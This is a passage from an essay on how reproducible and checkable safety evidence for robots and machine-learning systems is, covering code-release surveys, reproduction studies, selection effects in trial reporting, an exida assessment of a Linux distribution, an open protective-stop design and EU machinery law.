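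| Paper downloaded | 55,377 | 100% |
| Link that looked like the paper's own code | 42,181 | 76% |
| Working download | 31,186 | 56% |
| Training or test code in the download | 25,376 | 46% |
| Trained weights | 11,656 | 21% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues say that most of the failures were dead links. Some of the lost links had never pointed to the paper's own code, because the language model occasionally picked a link to somebody else's tool. Other downloads contained only a short description, sometimes with a promise that the code was "coming soon". Zhou and colleagues counted over 60% of NeurIPS 2021 papers as having code, but this stricter method finds training or test code for 38%. Links that died in the meantime could explain part of the difference.

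The last row matters most for neural certificates, because nobody can verify them without the weights. Only about a fifth of these papers released weights, although some of the others were theoretical and had none to release.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences. Their figures support this for training code, which fell from 47% to 36% of papers at NeurIPS. But the share of papers with either training or test code hardly changed at ICLR and ICML.

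None of these surveys records whether a robotics paper's code includes the safety certificate, a file stating the property, the verifier's version and settings, or a proof, so a project with only a training script counts the same as one with all of these. In a neighbouring field, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys AI systems that carry out research and finds that 83% release code but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces, which a reader needs to confirm that the code produced the reported number.

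Authors withhold material for several reasons. Zhou and colleagues mention the extra work and the risk of publishing code with errors. Hicsonmez and colleagues add that the programmer may have left or that an employer may want to keep the code from competitors. Academics also compete, and *Publishing Identifiable Experiment Code And Configuration Is Important, Good and Easy* (2012), a paper on robotics experiments, considers the argument that if a rival needs six months to repeat an experiment, the original researchers gain a six-month lead. An auditor should treat the fear of releasing errors differently from the other reasons, because an audit is meant to find errors in the code.

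### What happened when outsiders ran the code

Cervera tried to run the code from the 30 ICRA papers in his sample by following the authors' instructions. Only one project worked without changes. Four had complete instructions, but one of those told the user to run a file that didn't exist. Most of the others failed because they needed a library that the authors hadn't mentioned, or a particular version of one. After repairs, Cervera got 16 of the 30 running, and he believed the rest were fixable with more time. He tested only whether the programs started and ran, so the 16 successes don't confirm the papers' results.

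The problem also occurs outside robotics. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, examined 296 projects written in R, a language for statistics. They could still retrieve 264, and 98.8% had no formal list of the software they needed. They built a program to work out the missing requirements, but only about 26% of the projects then ran without an error.

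Cervera's remedy, described in *Run to the Source* (2023), is to build a container automatically and archive it beside the code. A container is a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. Archiving it matters because a reader who has only the recipe for the container may download newer libraries five years later and get a different program. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) states the general warning in its title. Docker is the most familiar container software.

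Code that runs may still not reproduce the published number. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,463 results from 36 machine learning papers. Five people reran each experiment on separate servers. They could use AI coding tools but had to inspect the scripts themselves. The reruns agreed with the published number for 70.3% of the results and disagreed for 12.5%. Missing files, software conflicts or bugs blocked another 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or access that was restricted.

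These papers were better than average, since Wang and colleagues chose them from 50 papers with code after dropping six whose material was unavailable and eight that needed too much computing or a closed AI model. Their test for agreement is also generous when results vary a lot, because a published number passes if it is within about three standard deviations of the average of the five reruns. If the reruns score 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, any published score from 76 to 124 passes. That may be reasonable for a noisy measurement, but a reader who wants to know whether a robot's collision rate is 1% or 2% also needs the interval, not just the pass or fail result.

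Better packaging makes results much easier to reproduce. Using the authors' original code, four AI models reproduced results that human testers had already confirmed 76.4% of the time. With a package that contained repaired code, an installation script, a launcher for each experiment and a written guide, they succeeded 92.6% of the time. The repairs can mislead an auditor, because fixing a bug in a safety controller can hide that the original was unsafe. Wang and colleagues' guide lists every change and separates fixes that make the code run from fixes that make it correct, so a reader can see what the original would have done.

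*RECLAIM* (2026) measures what a reader loses when authors withhold material. The strongest AI agent in its tests reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of papers without weights and 12% of papers without code. The three groups contain different papers, and a stronger agent might raise every figure, but the order is as expected. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped, but an outside reader doesn't get that help.

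### Checking logs and scores instead

Since many authors will not or cannot release everything, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences check fewer materials but check them for every paper. Authors would submit the logs of their main experiments, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. In a later stage, authors would also submit the system's raw outputs and the script that scores them. A reviewer would run the script, and the conference would publish a rating of consistent, inconclusive or inconsistent. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example because their data are private.

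The proposal would take reviewers little time. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. The proposal would catch copying errors and faulty scoring, such as the bugs that reversed the safety ranking on the VLA-Arena leaderboard. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that it would not catch forged outputs. They also restrict it to experiments that run entirely on computers, which excludes trials with physical robots.

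Robotics conferences could adapt the practice of submitting raw output. For trials, authors would submit one record per run and the script that counts collisions. For certificates, they would submit the certificate or proof itself. This is much stronger evidence than a trial log, which can be forged convincingly, because a sound checker rejects a forged proof.

### One clean record out of twenty

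Even if every published paper came with complete material, readers would still not see the experiments that nobody wrote up. Suppose a controller causes a collision in 3% of trials. The chance that it completes 100 trials without one is

$$0.97^{100}\approx 4.8\%.$$

If 20 teams each test such a controller, the chance that at least one of them gets a clean record is

$$1-(1-0.048)^{20}\approx 62\%.$$

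If only the team with no collisions publishes, readers see 100 clean trials and calculate an upper limit of 2.95% on the failure rate, slightly below the true 3%. The records of all 20 teams together would show about 60 collisions in 2,000 trials. This can happen without dishonesty, and the team that publishes may not know that the other 19 exist.

Suppose that two of the 20 controllers fail in 0.1% of trials and the other 18 fail in 3%. On average, the two good ones produce 1.8 clean records and the 18 bad ones produce 0.86, so about a third of the clean records come from controllers that fail 30 times as often as the good ones.

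When a single team tries all 20 controllers, it can remove most of the distortion by reporting how many it tried. A reader can then use a 99.75% confidence level for each test instead of 95%, which keeps the chance of any error among the 20 below 5%. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 2.95% to 5.8%. The team can also run 100 new trials on the controller it chose. If that controller fails 3% of the time, it has a 4.8% chance of completing all 100 without a failure.

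A certificate that a sound verifier accepts is valid no matter how many earlier candidates the verifier rejected. But if the verifier has a bug, a team that keeps submitting candidates until one passes may end up with an invalid certificate that the bug lets through. The number of attempts also matters for any claim that a method usually produces valid certificates.

### What a report of a failure should contain

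Most reports of failure are too vague to check. From "The method did not work on our robot", a reader cannot tell whether the method was bad or the robot had a hardware fault, such as a loose cable. For the naive certificate of the robot that brakes before a wall, a useful report could consist of just the candidate ($h=p$), the braking limit, the time step and one state from which full braking still ends inside the wall.

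A report of a neural certificate that failed verification needs to include the rejected weights, the verifier's version and settings, and its exact result, because a timeout does not show that the certificate is invalid. It should also state how many candidates the team tried, how they differed, and how much computing time each received. A report of a failed trial should include the log of the run, the software version, and the number of runs before and after it.

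*Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that machine learning researchers should publish more negative results. It says that open and usable code matters even more for a failure than for a success, because readers will otherwise suspect a programming mistake. It also asks researchers to explain why the method failed, or at least to suggest questions that would help others find out. An explanation is valuable, but a team with a solid counterexample should publish even without one, because the counterexample already warns people who use the same certificate.

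### Attempts to publish failures

In 2015 the robotics conference IROS hosted a workshop called Failures in Real Robots. Its organisers, D'Haro, Niculescu and colleagues (2015), complained that journals favour success and that researchers hide failures to protect their reputations. They cited a study of more than 4,600 papers from many sciences, in which the share reporting negative results fell from 30% in 1990 to 14% in 2007.

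The workshop accepted nine papers. One team built a small manipulator that was supposed to move without rotating, and traced its unwanted motion partly to irregularities in off-the-shelf joints. Another built, tested and redesigned a spring-powered joint twice, and reported three problems and five lessons. Other engineers can use such details, but none of the nine papers was about a failed safety certificate. The organisers had also asked for "failure to success" stories, which favoured teams that eventually fixed their robots over teams that gave up. D'Haro and colleagues planned to repeat the workshop and to invite teams from robot competitions to discuss what went wrong.

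Machine learning has had more regular outlets for negative results. Karl and colleagues list a NeurIPS workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which was still active in 2023, and a workshop on negative results in language processing. An online journal for negative results had published little in the years before 2024. Journals that welcome replications offer another route, since a replication may not reproduce the original result. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* now has a track for papers that reimplement and test its earlier articles. In robotics, Robohub's *the importance of research reproducibility in robotics* announced that *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* would accept reproducible experiments in a format called "R-articles".

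Preregistration addresses the selection effect more directly. Researchers publish their plan before they collect data, so readers can see when a result is missing. Karl and colleagues say that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning by 2024, despite a NeurIPS workshop on it, and they suspect that the field moves too fast. In robotics, Jiang's frozen plans for the VLA-Arena tests come close, but outsiders can't learn about an abandoned study from a plan that stays private.

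Karl and colleagues suggest a lighter version in which reviewers first judge a paper with its results removed, then see the results in a second round. If all 20 teams in the example above submitted papers this way, reviewers could not favour the clean record in the first round. This would help only if teams submitted their plans before running the trials, or at least submitted their failures too.

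### Poor effort and reviewers' time

A common objection is that a failure may only show that the researchers did poor work, such as choosing bad settings or making a programming mistake. Karl and colleagues reply that a success can also depend on lucky settings or carefully chosen data, so reviewers should demand good experiments in both cases. This is fair, but they treat all failures alike. A state that violates a certificate refutes it no matter how careless the person who found it was. The objection is much stronger against a failed search for a certificate, because a better search might have succeeded.

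When a search finds no certificate, authors can test whether the search is at fault by running it on a system known to have one, such as a solved problem in BarrierBench. If it fails there too, the search is probably at fault. If it succeeds, its failure on the new system is stronger evidence that no certificate exists, though not proof.

The other objection is that reviewers have too little time. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, and every project produces more failures than successes. Karl and colleagues trust a healthy review process to select the failures worth publishing, which is optimistic when referees have passed a safety theorem with a two-line counterexample. Karl and colleagues also want reviewers to favour surprising failures in new methods, arguing that nobody needs to read about obvious ones. This makes sense for a journal article, but it would not remove the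 selection effect, because most of the 19 missing records in the example are dull, each showing a few collisions in 100 trials.

Uninteresting failures don't need their own articles or much review. A team can state the number of attempts in one sentence of its paper and put the failed runs in the same archive as the successful one. Karl and colleagues want authors to describe failed attempts in an appendix, but they advise against giving credit for it because some authors would then invent failures. Reviewers can focus on failures that contradict a published guarantee. When such a failure comes with a counterexample, a program can often check the counterexample in seconds.

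## Safety cases and paid assessors

Companies that sell robots and safety equipment hire an assessor to review their evidence, and rarely submit it to a journal for peer review. The assessor reads the evidence in private and issues a report or certificate, and the public usually sees only the conclusion.

The assessor often works from a safety case, which splits one large claim into smaller ones. For the robot that brakes before a wall, the large claim is that it never touches the wall. That claim depends on a valid certificate, a brake that always slows the robot by at least 1 m/s², accurate sensors and a controller that reacts in time. A proof supports the claim about the certificate, but the claim about the brake needs tests with worn brakes and sloping floors. Someone who sees only the large claim can't tell whether anyone ran those tests.

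### What a safety integrity level means

Many assessors work to IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people. Ladkin (2025) explains its main terms in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. A safety function reduces an unacceptable risk to an acceptable one, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone opens its cage. A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliable that function must be.

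SIL 4 is the strictest of the four levels. At SIL 3, a function that a machine needs at most once a year must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A function that it needs more often must have a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours. Showing that hourly rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would require running a single machine for about 3,400 years without a failure.

The standard therefore also prescribes how developers must work. This matters most for software, which doesn't wear out and fails because of mistakes in its design. Software receives a "systematic capability" instead of a SIL, and software that is essential to a SIL 3 function needs a systematic capability of 3. A "SIL 3" label in a software advertisement doesn't mean that anybody measured the software's failure rate.

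### How exida assessed a version of Linux

Much robot software, including the Safe-ROS inspection robot's, runs on operating systems that no assessor has approved for safety. Codethink, a British software company, wants approval for CTRL OS, its version of Linux, and hired the certification body exida to assess it. *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025) reports the findings. Every page is marked "confidential information", but Codethink offers the report to anyone who fills in a form.

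Codethink and exida first agreed on a plan. Two exida assessors then worked through a checklist drawn from the standard, deciding for each requirement whether Codethink's documents covered it or it did not apply. They reviewed the safety case, design, hazard analysis and development process, and held three meetings with Codethink between August 2023 and February 2025. Their evidence was mainly a snapshot of 101 files from February 2025.

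CTRL OS schedules critical programs in real time, detects when one exceeds its time budget or misses a deadline, and can terminate programs. On the wall robot, these safety features could catch a braking command that came too late, but would not catch one that came on time but relied on the wrong braking figure.

Moore concludes that Codethink's process meets the relevant SIL 3 requirements and that this "baseline" assessment completes the argument that the process complies with the standard. Codethink must still finish the process and submit CTRL OS for a final assessment before the system can count as capable of SIL 3 use. The baseline assessment leaves out hardware, and exida reviewed the test plans but not the test results. The report gives no software version because exida considered it irrelevant at this stage. The report therefore supports a claim about how Codethink develops CTRL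 OS, but not a claim that any particular copy passed its tests.

Codethink's announcement (2025) goes further than the report, saying that the assessment validates the safety argument for using CTRL OS in systems up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. It also claims independent confirmation that the approach satisfies both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. However, exida assessed the system against IEC 61508, and its ISO 26262 experts only ensured compatibility. One benefit of publishing the report is that readers can compare it with the announcement and see this difference.

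In October 2025, Codethink announced that exida had also approved the Trustable Software Framework, the development method behind CTRL OS. The approval covers only the method, which developers can still apply badly. In March 2026, Codethink still described a successful assessment of CTRL OS itself as a future milestone.

An outsider cannot repeat exida's work from the report, which lists the 101 files by name but does not include them or the completed checklist. The report also gives no hashes of the files, so if Codethink later published its safety manual, a reader could not confirm that exida had assessed the same text. The assessment plan's file name includes "Certification and Advisory Services", which suggests that exida may have advised Codethink as well as assessed it. Moore does not explain what advice, if any, exida gave.

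### Experts who could not tell what the report certifies

Ladkin read the report and asked Codethink what the claim was. A safety function belongs to a particular system, such as a pressure vessel in a chemical plant, and that function determines the capability required of the software. CTRL OS is general-purpose software that isn't tied to any such system, so Ladkin saw no way to assign it a level and could not tell what it was supposed to be suitable for.

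Codethink's chairman, Sherwood (2025), replied that, as he understood it, exida regards CTRL OS as "a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage". Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a mechanism detects. The report gives no figure for it. Sherwood also pointed out that car suppliers get software certified before anyone has chosen a vehicle for it.

Another member of the list, Jones (2025), found the report "somewhat impenetrable" and thought the same of exida's reports on industrial devices such as flowmeters. Ladkin disagreed about the device reports, because page 2 of each states exactly which requirements exida certifies the device for.

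A flowmeter is also sold before anyone has chosen a plant for it, so the lack of a particular system cannot be the whole problem. The flowmeter has one narrow job, and its certificate states the requirements for that job. A final certificate for CTRL OS could similarly give a capability for each of the four features, and the hardware and conditions it assumes.

### Publishing evidence before the certificate

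The Open Source Safety Consortium, whose founding members include Polymath Robotics, wants to release safety evidence before it has a certificate. In its 2026 announcement, *Open Source Safety Consortium*, it promises hazard analyses, safety requirements, tests, assumptions and known gaps for open-source components, all versioned to match the code. The first example is a wireless protective stop, a button that halts a robot from a distance. The consortium plans to publish its firmware, hardware designs and draft safety case together. Polymath already uses the prototype, which has no safety certificate, though the consortium aims for the rigour of SIL 3.

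*Protective Stop* (2026), a page from the Open Source Hardware Association (OSHWA), describes how a remote stop button for a robot works. OSHWA's certificate confirms that the design is open, not that it is safe. The remote control reads the button through two channels, one on each core of its processor, and sends the robot a message ten times a second. A program on the robot stops the robot if a "stop" message arrives or the messages cease. *Protective Stop* claims that every failure mode leads to "no message", which stops the robot.

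One counterexample would refute that claim. A reader with the design could build the remote, drain its battery, jam its radio and freeze each core in turn, checking whether it keeps sending permission to move after any of these faults. Both channels are on one chip, so damage or a programming error might affect them in the same way. The program on the robot needs testing too, because if it freezes, the robot may keep moving when messages stop, unless the motors need continual permission from that program.

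The list of known gaps may be the most useful part of the plan, because other developers can use it to decide where to look first. Publishing the plan makes an independent check possible, but users are relying on the designers until somebody reports having done one.

In 2018, the driverless-car company Voyage released a library of its safety processes and test procedures under a free licence. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the project, *Open Autonomous Safety*, records 93 copies made by other people and shows that the last change came in June 2018, less than eight weeks after the project began.

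A reader of Voyage's library of test procedures can look for hazards that no procedure covers, and another company can run the procedures on its own cars. But the procedures alone don't show that Voyage's cars passed. A reader would need the full trial records to check that. To check a claim about crashes on public roads, a reader would need the mileage and a list of every incident.

### What European law requires

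The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It covers most industrial robots but excludes cars, aircraft and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories.

Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products and declare them compliant. For six categories, they must involve an outside assessor, called a notified body. Two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. The notified body may examine the design and a specimen of the product, approve and audit the manufacturer's quality system, or test an individual machine. A certificate for a design lasts at most five years.

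The EU Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving" in its main list of 38 definitions. According to Intertek (2025), a testing company, the term covers even networks that stop learning before sale, because they evolved during training. On that reading, most neural barrier functions used as safety components would need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells assessments, so it gains from a broad definition. Elsewhere, the regulation refers to hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" that the manufacturer can foresee when the machine goes on sale. That wording fits a machine that keeps learning better than one that has stopped. The European Commission is preparing guidance, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the guidance's editors had not fully agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions by October 2026.

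The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules in July 2026 but left the January 2027 date unchanged. It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

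Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that people must be able to trace and investigate failures. The Machinery Regulation already requires some records but gives the public little access to them.

| Material | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and declaration of conformity | Buyers and users; digital declarations must be online |
| Technical file, including risk assessment and test reports | The notified body, if there is one, and public authorities |
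| Source code of safety software | National authorities that need it to check compliance and give reasons |
| Records of a self-evolving system's safety decisions, kept for one year | National authorities that give reasons |
| Notified body's report on a design | Authorities; others only if the manufacturer agrees |
| Refusals of a design certificate | The applicant, authorities and other notified bodies |

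These rules therefore give an injured worker no right to see the safety records of the machine that caused the injury, or a researcher any right to see the weights of a neural certificate they want to check. Even for authorities, the rules fit ordinary programs better than networks, because the regulation defines source code as text that humans can understand, which hardly describes a list of weights. An authority could still ask for the weights under a broader rule that entitles it to all information necessary to demonstrate compliance.

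Two rules make it harder for a manufacturer to shop around for a lenient assessor. The manufacturer must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must inform the others. These rules reduce the selection effect that arises when only successful attempts become known. The public does not learn of the refusals, so an outsider still can't count the failed attempts.

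### Reasons for secrecy, and some replies

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a network's weights may take years of data to produce and a competitor could copy them in seconds. The Machinery Regulation therefore protects trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest.

The assumptions behind a certificate are usually much less valuable to a competitor. Anyone who buys the robot can time its stop, so a company loses little by publishing the robot's braking figure, reaction time and steepest permitted slope. An outsider needs these figures to find a fault like the wall robot's weak brake. exida's list of evidence includes a file whose name suggests it contains CTRL OS's assumptions of use, and Codethink could release that file without the rest.

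Security is a better reason to delay publishing details of a safety case than to keep them secret permanently. If a safety case describes a way to block a robot's stop signal, the company should repair the fault before publishing the details. Some weaknesses can't be repaired, such as a sensor's inability to detect thin poles. Publishing these might help an attacker, but users will probably encounter them by accident far more often than anyone exploits them on purpose.

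Companies also worry about liability, because an injured person's lawyer can quote a hazard analysis in court to show that the company knew about a danger. But the regulation already requires manufacturers to tell users about the risks that remain after all protective measures. A company that hides such a risk breaks this rule and may fare worse in court.

A company could publish its whole safety case with the code and weights blacked out, leaving every claim and assumption visible. It could add a hash of each hidden file, so a court or a second assessor could later confirm which version the first assessor saw. But the company would decide what to black out, and a reader couldn't tell whether a hidden page contained a trade secret or a failed test.

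Several assessors with full access could check those decisions under a confidentiality agreement. If each of three assessors has an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. Their mistakes would not be fully independent, though, especially if they used the same checklist, just as two verifiers that share a library can share its bugs. An assessor chosen and paid by the manufacturer also has a reason to be lenient, although it has a reputation to protect. A customer, an insurer or a trade union should therefore choose at least one assessor. The European procedure requires only one notified body, which the manufacturer chooses, so adding more assessors would require a separate agreement.

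### Why reused evidence does not certify a new machine

Evidence is expensive, so developers want to reuse it. In the mailing-list discussion, Thomas (2025) asked whether most of an operating system's assessment for one safety function could serve for another. Some evidence about a component also applies to a new machine, provided that the machine uses the same version under the same conditions. For example, the choice of robot does not affect whether the protective stop's remote stops transmitting when its battery fails.

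Stopping distance does depend on the robot. Suppose the robot's program waits 0.3 s after the last message before it brakes. The wall robot, which moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², covers 0.6 m while waiting and 2 m while braking, so it stops in 2.6 m. Now suppose a mining company fits the same device to a haul truck that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² on level ground. The truck needs 28 m to stop, or about 52 m on a 10% downhill slope, where gravity cancels about half of the braking.

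The evidence for the stop button is equally good in all these cases, but it doesn't establish any of the distances. In its announcement, the consortium also uses a haul truck as its example and warns that the truck needs its own braking evidence and validation at the mine.

A long record in other uses doesn't solve the problem either. ELISA (2024), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, points out that businesses' wide trust in Linux is not enough reason to trust it where lives are at stake. Probably nobody will record a failure if a web server responds 50 ms late, but a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 10 cm in that time.

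A component's safety evidence is easiest to reuse when its safety manual lists the assumptions that the evidence depends on, as the manual for CTRL OS does, according to exida's report. A company building a new machine can then check each assumption, such as the processor type or the longest permitted delay. If one is false for that machine, the company needs new evidence for every claim that depends on it.

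Updates raise the same problem even when the machine doesn't change. exida allows Codethink to modify CTRL OS without a new assessment if Codethink follows the approved process, which exida plans to check in later audits. The Machinery Regulation is stricter about certified designs and requires the manufacturer to get further approval for any change that may affect compliance. A company that modifies somebody else's machine becomes its legal manufacturer if the original manufacturer didn't plan for the change, the change creates or increases a danger, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. The company must then assess the modified machine and declare that it complies, and can't rely on the old certificate alone.

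The consortium wants to find out how much of its evidence other developers can reuse, what still needs independent review, and whether reuse saves more work than it takes to adapt and maintain the material. Answering these questions would require developers who adopt the protective stop to publish what they reused, what they had to redo and which assumptions failed on their machines.
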